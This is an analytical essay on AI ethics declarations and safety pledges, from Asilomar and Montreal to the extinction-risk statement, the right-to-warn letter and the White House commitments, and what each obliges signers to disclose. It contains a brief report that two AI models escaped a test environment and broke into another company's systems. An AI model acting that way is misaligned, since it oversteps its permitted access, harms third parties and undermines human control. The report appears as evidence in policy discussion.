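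Principle 9 describes the people who design and build advanced AI as stakeholders in the moral implications of their work, with "a responsibility and opportunity to shape those implications". Someone can shape them by warning the public or by quietly improving a safety filter, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Asilomar Principle 21 matters most for catastrophic risk. It requires that risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is usually the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected impact would be eight million deaths, so a signer could not dismiss the risk merely because it was unlikely. Principle 21 is also one of only three principles that use "must", while most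 of the others use "should".

Asilomar principle 21 does not specify who must plan or whether they must tell anyone. Whether it implies a duty to speak depends on who can reduce the risk. If a company can remove the danger by retraining its model, it could comply without telling anyone. If the model might help someone make a new virus, reducing the risk could also require vaccines and disease surveillance, which companies that train AI models do not provide. The public bodies that do provide them can't plan for a danger that nobody has told them about.

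A similar argument applies to principle 6, under which AI systems should be safe, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Somebody would have to show outsiders the evidence if outsiders are to verify that a system is safe, but not if verification by the company's own staff is enough. A signer could also argue that verification is not applicable or feasible for a particular system.

The Montreal Declaration (2018) demands more disclosure than the Asilomar Principles. Under clause 5.4, errors, security breaches and unexpected or undesirable effects "must imperatively be reported" when they are discovered, including to the people affected. Of the proposed oaths, perhaps only Gams's is as firm. Under clause 8.3, a system must pass tests before it reaches the market, even if it is free, and those tests must be open to the relevant authorities. Clause 5.3 requires that the authorities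 also have access to the code, so that they can check it.

Clause 8.5 is the only one in either text that requires developers to tell the public about faults in their systems. It applies to public institutions and to businesses in sectors that "pose a significant danger to personal integrity and social organization". It does not cover individual researchers, and it uses "should" where clause 5.4 uses "must".

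Other clauses favour secrecy. If someone is very likely to misuse a system in a way that endangers public health or safety, clause 8.2 calls it "prudent to restrict open access and public dissemination to its algorithm". This conflicts with clause 5.10, under which AI research should stay open to all. Under the Montreal Declaration's rule for such conflicts, each principle limits the others, so the exception for dangerous algorithms can override the general preference for openness. But 8.2 restricts only the algorithm, so a researcher could obey it and still tell people that the algorithm is dangerous.

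### What the signers owe the legislator

Suppose the researcher who has seen the alarming test results, and whose manager wants silence until the launch, signed the Asilomar principles years ago. Lying to the legislator by saying the tests found nothing would violate principle 3, which calls for healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers. Declining to answer is easier to defend, because the principle is about researchers and policymakers in general, and a company could say that its policy staff handle that exchange. The researcher would have no clear duty to approach the legislator first. Oddly, principles 4 and 5 give the researcher a better reason to tell a rival company than to tell the legislator.

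The manager's order looks much worse if the researcher signed the Montreal Declaration, because the manager wants to keep the results secret until launch and clause 8.3 makes the tests open to the authorities before then. Even if "open" only means available to officials who ask, the legislator has asked. An individual legislator may not be a "relevant public authority" in the way a regulator is. However, the declaration is also addressed to politicians, whose citizens expect them to "anticipate the serious risks presented by AI development", and she cannot do that if researchers refuse to tell her about those risks.

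Clause 5.4 goes further and would have required a report before she called. It lists errors separately from undesirable effects, so an effect can be undesirable even when nothing has malfunctioned. A company might read the clause more narrowly and reply that it had no "undesirable effect" to report, because its model worked as designed and had not yet affected anyone. On that reading, the company would have to tell the authorities about a data leak but not about a model that could help a murderer kill thousands of people, which seems hard to justify.

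A better defence for the researcher is that the clause doesn't specify who must make the report. It may be the company's job, and in most cases a junior employee could reasonably leave it to the people in charge. But once a manager has ordered silence, the researcher knows that the company will not report in time. The prudence principle requires "every person involved in AI development" to take appropriate measures to avoid harm, and going to the authorities then looks like an appropriate measure. The researcher could tell them what kind of danger the tests revealed and, as clause 8.2 recommends, withhold the details that would help someone exploit it.

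Under clause 9.5 of the Montreal Declaration, it is unreasonable to blame developers for harm caused by a system that has proved reliable and was used as intended. Developers who hid test results suggesting that the system was unreliable would lose this protection.

Suppose instead that a researcher has no test results but has read widely about AI and concluded that the next generation of models will probably escape human control. The researcher has discovered no error or flaw, so clauses 5.4 and 8.5 of the Montreal Declaration do not apply, and none of its 62 clauses mentions human extinction. The prudence principle requires people to anticipate harm "as far as possible". A public warning might be an appropriate response, but so might a change of research topic.

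Principle 21 of the Asilomar Principles, which experts negotiated, does apply to this colleague, because the expected impact of a catastrophe is always a forecast, but it contains no duty to report. The Montreal Declaration, which grew out of public workshops, does require disclosure in clause 5.4, though only of faults that somebody has already found. A signer of both could reasonably argue that forecasts under principle 21 should be reported as clause 5.4 requires. But neither document contains that rule, and a signer who disagreed could point this out.

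### California's endorsement

On 30 August 2018 the California Legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in a resolution that the State Senate backed unanimously. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman behind the resolution, said it would reinforce the state's "competitive edge" in AI while helping to spread the benefits. The Future of Life Institute called the resolution historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

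In June 2023 Assembly Member Hoover introduced a second resolution, with 70 sponsors from both parties. This resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), reprints all the principles and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI and for public policy. Its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the author.

The second resolution passed the Assembly and was referred to a judiciary committee on 23 August 2023, the last action on record. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. California's two-year legislative session ended that day and unfinished measures lapsed, so the resolution probably died in committee. Its failure made little practical difference, because neither it nor the one that was adopted required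 researchers to answer a California legislator's questions.

### What became of race avoidance

Principle 5 is titled "Race Avoidance", but its text is milder. Teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but they can compete as hard as they like if they maintain those standards. Several prominent signers went on to compete. Hassabis has led Google DeepMind throughout, Sutskever became OpenAI's chief scientist and later started his own company, and Musk founded xAI. Their rivalry alone does not show that they broke the principle. To judge that, outsiders would need to know whether the companies had cut corners, which the principle gives them no right to find out.

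In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. As Blue and Hogan recount, the institute criticised the industry by quoting principle 20, under which people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and complaining that this was not happening. The letter has 31,810 signatures, more than five times as many as the principles, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed both, and Musk announced xAI less than four months after the letter.

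The letter shows one way a declaration without penalties can still be useful. Many of the industry's leaders had already endorsed the view that advanced AI calls for careful planning, so the letter could go straight to the complaint that the planning was inadequate. A legislator could similarly read principle 3 or 21 to a reluctant witness who had signed the Asilomar Principles and ask how the witness's silence fits with it.

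Principle 5 left it to AI teams to cooperate with each other, but nine years later many people in the industry had stopped relying on that. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement on 28 July 2026. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and chief scientists from OpenAI and Meta.

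### Does the Asilomar model serve the public?

The Future of Life Institute's choice of Asilomar recalled an earlier conference there on the hazards of genetic engineering. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues planned to insert genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects bacteria in the human gut, which worried other scientists. In 1974 a committee led by Berg published an open letter calling for a halt to such experiments until people understood the hazards better, and researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar and agreed on safeguards that would let the work resume. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines for the research it funded.

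Blue and Hogan argue that this history should make people wary of the AI principles. Scientists remember the 1975 meeting as a triumph partly because it helped them avoid strict regulation. Berg thought it succeeded because it stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. Critics reply that this let the experts decide which risks counted and left everyone else to learn of the decision and defer to it. Blue and Hogan think the AI conference repeated the pattern, because an invited group settled the terms of debate before the public had joined it. They argue that this contained controversy and left the industry in control.

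The biologists nonetheless publicly disclosed a danger in their own research and stopped the research while they studied it, which the AI principles don't require. They also paused before writing their rules, whereas the call to pause AI came six years after the principles. Anyone who wants candor from AI researchers might wish they had followed the biologists' example more closely in both respects.

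Blue and Hogan's case is stronger on conflicts of interest. In 2000, organisers of the 1975 meeting and other scholars held a reunion to consider whether its model still worked. They concluded that it did not, partly because commercial interests in genetics had given scientists conflicts of interest. The conflict in AI was at least as plain in 2017, when people from companies that hoped to profit from AI helped decide which principles should guide it. This may help explain why the principles contain no duty to tell the public about danger, although the 90 per cent threshold could also have kept out such a duty without anyone having bad motives.

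Other parts of their argument are weaker. They write that much of the conference centred on what innovation to permit, how to "circumvent regulation" and the inevitability of superintelligence. But one of the sessions they cite asked how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI, which doesn't suggest an effort to avoid regulation. They also object that a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers might mean harmony with industry. The phrase is vague, but it could also include frank disagreement.

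The organisers' later conduct also counts against the charge that they wanted self-regulation. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined a call for new US policies on AI, titled "AI Licensing for a Better Future". In 2025 it published a statement, now with more than 106,000 signatures, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The condition about public support is close to what Blue and Hogan asked for. But the institute does not build AI, and its change of approach does not bind the company leaders who signed its principles.

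### Principles before rules

Supporters of declarations say that shared norms have to come before regulation. Jessica Cussins, who led the Future of Life Institute's policy work, said in 2018 that AI needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics", and that California's endorsement helped establish values that policymakers and researchers could share. Dilhac told the Canadian MPs that the sequence was ethical principles, then standards, regulations and legislation. He compared the Montreal text to the Declaration of Helsinki, which sets out ethical principles for medical research and is not legally binding either.

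The Declaration of Helsinki is an encouraging precedent, but it gained much of its force because ethics committees and medical journals began to require researchers to follow it. A researcher who ignored it could lose the chance to run a trial or publish the results. Catherine Régis, a law professor who helped write the Montreal Declaration, seems to agree that enforcement matters. She told Innovating Canada that the framework "must evolve with binding norms", with sanctions for people who break them.

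In *Action IA* (2024), the record of a conference in Montreal, Antoine Congost of the research consortium IVADO describes some of the ways organisations used the Montreal Declaration in its first five and a half years. Quebec's financial regulator and a university laboratory published recommendations for AI in finance. The university's hospital made an online guide for entrepreneurs, and the declaration's scientific team contributed to work on standards at the OECD and UNESCO. Congost says entrepreneurs also use the declaration to prepare for future regulations, which share many of its concepts.

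The effects are harder to see inside the organisations that signed. Congost reports that most of them still consider the text relevant, but few say they have observed any change in how they work. Some value it for their reputation, because a public commitment to responsible AI helps to attract staff, funding and partners. Many also see a tension between ethics and competitiveness. The organisations are describing themselves, so they are probably more likely to overstate the changes than to understate them. The new projects have also been modest. The Montreal Declaration's *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities* (2023) announced a grant of $13,276.

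The clearest way to turn the Montreal principles into enforceable rules is through other professions. Several of Quebec's professional orders, which can discipline their members, have signed the declaration, including those for notaries, physiotherapists, land surveyors and medical technologists. In 2023 Régis and Marco Laverdière published a model code of ethics for health professionals who use AI. If an order adopted a rule like clause 5.4, a physiotherapist who hid a fault in a diagnostic program could face a disciplinary hearing, but the researcher who built the program would have no such body to answer to.

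## What signing a statement on extinction risk commits a person to

The best-known signed statement about AI is one sentence of 22 words. In the *Statement on AI Risk*, the signers call for reducing the danger of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside" other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. The signers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

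### What the 22 words assert

People who sign the statement assert that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, and perhaps also call on governments to treat it as one. In doing so, they imply that the risk exists. They do not promise to do anything themselves.

The signers did not have to agree on how large the risk of extinction is. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that they did not specify what the dangers were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do it. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in two could both sign honestly. Neither would break a promise by doing nothing afterwards, because the statement calls for a "global priority" without assigning the work to anyone in particular.

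The organisers kept the one-sentence statement vague on purpose. In the preamble, they explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help. A longer text listing causes and remedies would probably have lost the signature of everyone who disagreed with one of the items.

The Center for AI Safety verified signers by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). A legislator can therefore be fairly sure that the people listed did sign, but much less sure what each of them believes. The Center also noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. Yann LeCun, who had signed the Asilomar Principles, did not sign this statement.

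### Common knowledge

The organisers' second aim was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The further steps matter when people will act only if others do. Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, both fear that AI could kill everyone. Each would say so at a staff meeting, but only if sure that the other would speak too. A friend separately tells each of them, in confidence, about the other's fears. But Ana doesn't know that Ben has heard about hers. For all she knows, he thinks he is alone and will say nothing, so she says nothing either, and Ben reasons the same way. If they both sign a public list and see each other reading it, each learns that the other knows they are both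 worried, which removes the doubt.

A list of signatures can make the signers' opinions common knowledge, but not the risk itself. Readers don't learn from it what a company has found in its tests. They learn the signers' opinions only if the signers actually hold them, because people can't know something that isn't true. Anyone who signs without believing the statement is therefore working against its purpose as well as being dishonest.

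Common knowledge exists within a particular group, and the statement may have created it more effectively inside the AI industry than outside. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, called this "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Zeteo's journalists asked why they had all taken so long to speak up, yet the heads of three leading companies had signed a sentence about extinction more than three years earlier. The public had evidently not learned from that sentence how worried the staff were, and could hardly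 have done so, since its 22 words gave no figure for the risk.

Coxon also made a more serious charge, that many executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but softened their wording in the press "to sound sensible." He named nobody in that post, and choosing calm words is not always misleading. Two weeks later Altman and Amodei both warned the United Nations about people losing control of AI, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported. But if an executive signed the 2023 statement and then gave interviewers the impression that the danger was remote, the signature would make the interviews look more misleading.

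### A signer who did not believe it

Some people think that a person who asserts a grave risk has a duty to mean it, to correct the record after a change of mind, to answer questions, and to act accordingly. One signer's experience is a good test of the first two duties.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed the 22-word statement and was surprised by the headlines. Two days after its release, he wrote in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he thought belonged in "the same bucket" as AI. He considered spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

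Schneier did not lie, since he believed what he took the sentence to mean. His reading also has some merit. Most people don't expect a pandemic or a nuclear war to kill everyone, so the comparison suggests a milder danger than the word "extinction" does. The original page was also titled "Statement on AI Risk". The organisers have since republished the text as the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a title that would have been harder to misread.

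Newspapers read the statement literally. The *New York Times* ran Roose (2023) under the headline *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, which most of the signers could hardly call unfair. Richard Re interprets officials' oaths by what the public would understand the words to mean, and that test seems right for assertions too. On that test, a duty to mean a statement includes a duty to read it as its audience will, which is easy to do when the statement is only 22 words long.

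Schneier fulfilled the second duty well by correcting the record quickly, under his own name, and explaining how the mistake happened. It is harder to say how widely a correction must circulate, since millions of people saw the headlines and his post went to readers of his blog. Signing a statement also differs from making a remark, because the name stays on the list, where new readers take it as the signer's present opinion. Someone who changes their mind ought therefore to tell the organisers as well.

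The duty is weaker for signers who become more worried. A researcher whose estimate rises from 1 per cent to 40 per cent has nothing to correct, because the statement contains no estimate. Anyone who announces such a change does so voluntarily. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, did this in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

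### Answering for an assertion

People who sign a one-sentence statement that gives no reasons are more likely than most to be asked how they know. Scott Niekum, a signer who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, answered that question on NPR the day after the statement came out. He said AI had advanced too fast for anyone to have worked out the threats, which he thought ranged from near-term harms against minorities to later catastrophes (Michigan Public, 2023).

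How much a signer has to explain depends on why people gave their signature weight. The organisers sorted the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Nobody would expect the singer Grimes, who signed, to defend an estimate of extinction risk in detail. A scientist whose signature counts because of what they know about AI has asked the public to trust their judgment, and owes their reasons to anyone who asks.

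Suppose the researcher with the alarming test results had signed the statement, and the legislator asks whether they still believe it and why. An honest answer has to include the researcher's real reasons. If those include the unpublished results, citing published papers as the only basis would be misleading. The researcher could say that some of the evidence is confidential, and the legislator would then know what to ask the company for.

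Signing a statement on extinction risk commits a researcher to explaining, when asked, the grounds for believing that the risk exists. That is about as much candor as an assertion can support. A test suggesting that a model could help a terrorist kill a million people is evidence of a catastrophic risk, but a signer could reply that it has no bearing on whether humanity survives. Signing also doesn't oblige the researcher to call a legislator before she asks. A colleague who told her the same thing over lunch, without ever signing a statement, would owe her the same explanation.

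### From warnings to demands

Most of the later statements ask for something more definite than the 22-word statement does, as did the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, published two months before it. A professor who signed the letter was calling on other people to act, while an executive who signed was also calling on their own company and would look foolish if it didn't pause.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. One of its two conditions for lifting the ban is a broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably". Meeting that condition would require some candor in practice, because scientists can't reach a consensus on evidence that companies keep to themselves.

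The statement had about 32,000 signatures at an early count, and its website later listed 71,390. The signers range from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The names at the top of the list include Bengio, Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but nobody who runs a frontier AI company. Many of those companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, so a chief executive who signed would be asking governments to outlaw the company's own plans.

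In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the statement's lack of detail. He thinks it is valuable to create common knowledge that people don't want superintelligence under present conditions, and that doing so doesn't require proposing a particular policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, contains the most explicit demand for candor. One of its 33 clauses, "Capability Honesty", requires AI companies to provide "clear, accurate and honest representations of their systems' capabilities and limitations". Since companies must "provide" these, the clause seems to require more than not misleading people, although it doesn't specify who should receive them. An ability to help make a virus is a capability, so the clause would cover the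 researcher's test results. Another clause would make developers legally liable for misrepresenting what their systems can do.

Signers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* agree only with "the spirit" of its principles, and most of them are not the people it would require to be honest. No frontier AI company is among the organisations that endorse it on its website. Those organisations include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, which can't tell a legislator what a model did in its tests.

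Staff of AI companies wrote *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July request to the US government about slowing AI development. By a later count, 1,386 employees had signed it, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever. *Pacing the Frontier* contains no promise by its signatories, but it does report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning anyone's ability to control the results. The companies' own scientists are well placed to know what the companies believe, and they volunteered it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, commented that he had signed to help "establish common knowledge" that the industry might need ways to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing them without waiting for the government.

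Two other appeals from 2026 came mainly from outside the industry. According to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026), Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July and warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was eroding human control over decisions about survival. In the autumn, a group of online video creators began collecting signatures for Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, which the Center for AI Safety planned to deliver to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. A link on the site reads "skip to the pledge", but the text it leads to contains an assertion and a request, with no promise by the signer.

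| Statement | What the signers assert | What they ask for | Whom they ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | AI carries a risk of extinction | Priority for reducing it | Nobody in particular |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Planning for advanced AI is inadequate | A pause of at least six months | AI laboratories |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Nothing directly | A ban until two conditions hold | Nobody in particular |
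| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | AI should serve humanity | Honesty about capabilities, among much else | AI companies and lawmakers |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | AI progress may outrun human control | The means to slow it down | The US government |
| Team Human, 2026 | AI is outrunning human control | A global slowdown | Governments |

### Warning while building

IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) described the signers of the 22-word statement as prominent corporate leaders "developing the very technology they're cautioning against". If asserting a risk creates a duty to act accordingly, some of the most famous signers appear to have been breaching that duty from the day they signed.

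People who act against their own warnings do not always break a duty. A doctor who smokes can still sincerely tell her patients that smoking kills. If she also owned a cigarette factory, her patients would have more reason to wonder whether she meant it, but she would not have broken a promise.

The companies usually cite competition as their reason for continuing to build. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If that is right, a signer can consistently believe in the danger and keep building, provided that they support the collective measures they say the world needs. Altman's record on this point was awkward in 2023. DW reports that he often called for regulation but threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, then partly withdrew the threat. He may simply have thought it was a bad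 law. The 22-word statement doesn't commit signers to supporting any particular bill, which is one reason it is so hard to show that a signer has acted against it.

The argument from competition also has limits. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. In the month Coxon resigned, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. People can check whether the companies keep these pledges.

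Other critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when their chief executives described their models as dangerous. Experts told the reporter that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training its most advanced models.

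Publicity can't explain most of the 2023 signatures, because many of the signers were academics with nothing to sell. Warning of extinction is also an odd way to seek publicity when the president of the United States calls talk of such risks a "HOAX". Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Zeteo's journalists wondered whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company's shares were worth billions. That is a fair question to ask when judging how much weight a warning deserves as evidence. A chief executive gives up very little by signing, whereas Coxon gave up his job. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, so a legislator who dismissed it because of the motive could be making a terrible mistake.

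Schneier quotes an older complaint about distraction, which Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan made in 2023. They wrote that most signers probably thought runaway AI was a long way off, and concluded that more urgent harms, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by governments and companies to undermine freedom, deserved more weight. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had replied to this kind of objection in the press release, saying that society needed to deal with immediate risks and also prepare for later ones.

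By 2026 the premise about timing had become much weaker, since many of the people building AI thought the danger was close. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a version of the complaint that doesn't depend on timing. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside dangers that exist today, and that armies already use AI systems to kill people. Her point matters for candor because a company could talk freely about extinction and say little about its military contracts. Still, the two kinds of danger have begun to overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The break-in harmed the other company and was also evidence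 about whether people can keep control of AI.

### The right to warn

Some researchers wanted to say more than the 22-word statement did, but contracts they had signed stopped them. A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to reveal a company's secrets, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. Quartz reported in 2024 that OpenAI employees who refused to sign its strict agreements stood to lose their equity in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left that spring, having lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. After the terms became public in May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses or cancel equity they had already earned.

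On 4 June 2024, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked all advanced AI companies to go further. Eleven of the 13 signers worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any of these companies to sign by name. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

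The signers argue that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that nobody else does, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. The companies have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments supervise the companies properly, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements allow employees to raise concerns only with the companies. The signers add that ordinary whistleblower laws are little help, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worries the signers is legal.

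They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with financial benefits that employees have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees take concerns to the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
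4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

These would be promises by companies, and the signers want them to secure a right to warn people, which a researcher could still choose not to use. The signers come closest to binding themselves under the fourth principle, where they accept that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once a proper anonymous process exists, should try it before going public. So even the letter most directly about candor limits what its signers may disclose and never obliges them to disclose anything. If a company adopted all four principles, however, its researchers would lose their best excuse for keeping quiet about a danger, which is that their contracts forbid them to speak.

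OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and a new safety committee. A hotline run by the company meets only part of the second request, since it doesn't lead to a regulator or an independent organisation. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, the committee included many of the company's own board members. The signers had already written that they did not believe special corporate structures of this kind were enough.

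Two years later, more than a thousand employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. This is weak evidence of progress towards the third request, because the signers revealed no test results and criticised no company by name, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement. The replies to Coxon are somewhat better evidence, because Hubinger wrote under his own name that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. However, he was giving his opinion of the company's work, not publishing its secrets.

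The researcher whose manager wants silence until the launch would have to rely on the letter's fourth request, because the test results are confidential. If the company had no anonymous process, the signers would want the researcher to be free to go to the legislator at once. If it had one, the researcher would have to use it first and could go to the legislator only after it failed. The letter sets no time limit, so a board could still be considering the report when the model went on sale.

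## How AI companies have kept their public safety pledges

The right-to-warn letter asked companies to let their researchers speak about risks. A company can also publish its own test results without anyone's permission. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have made three sets of safety pledges at the request of governments, and outsiders have had enough time to check whether the companies kept the first set.

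### The 2023 and 2024 commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Most of the commitments concern what companies do with their own systems, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run it.

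Two of the eight commitments concern disclosure. In the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to reporting publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations, and to sharing information on managing AI risks with one another, governments, civil society and academics. The full text, excerpted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), is more detailed and more cautious. Companies should publish the safety evaluations they have conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities, but only as far as is responsible. They promise to "work toward" sharing information with governments about "dangerous or emergent capabilities".

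Suppose the company whose researcher has seen the alarming test results made these commitments. The promised public reports accompany a model's release, so the manager could insist on silence until the launch without breaking the promise to publish. After the launch, the manager could withhold the results as too dangerous to publish. The promise to share information about dangerous capabilities isn't tied to a launch, and it clearly covers a model's ability to help someone cause mass deaths. But a company that had told the government nothing could still say it was working toward sharing that information.

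The July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signer's own best, which brought in companies that trailed the leaders. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. They remained in effect after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

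In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Their main promise was to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would identify and handle severe risks. They also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, unless publication would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were still to share withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

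That last provision makes the Seoul text better on candor than the 2023 one, because a company with a good reason to keep a test result from the public would still have someone to tell.

### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each question, and each had to back every score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

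The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. These are the results for the questions closest to candor:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Share non-public information with other companies | 9 |
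| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Publish its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Share non-public information with governments | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities help sell a product. Fewer than a third published the tests that might have put customers off. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared information with the government. Both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models. OpenAI had the highest overall score but failed the question about reporting limitations, which required a company to describe the weaknesses of its own model and not just make general remarks about AI.

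The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 23 per cent, apparently because Palantir gets full marks in a chart but none in the text.) Protecting weights matters because someone who stole those of a dangerous model could remove its safeguards, but a company that described its defences in full would help thieves. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a zero on any of the others may mean that the company did nothing, or that it did a good deal without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think it fair to judge companies by their disclosures, given how publicly they made the promises.

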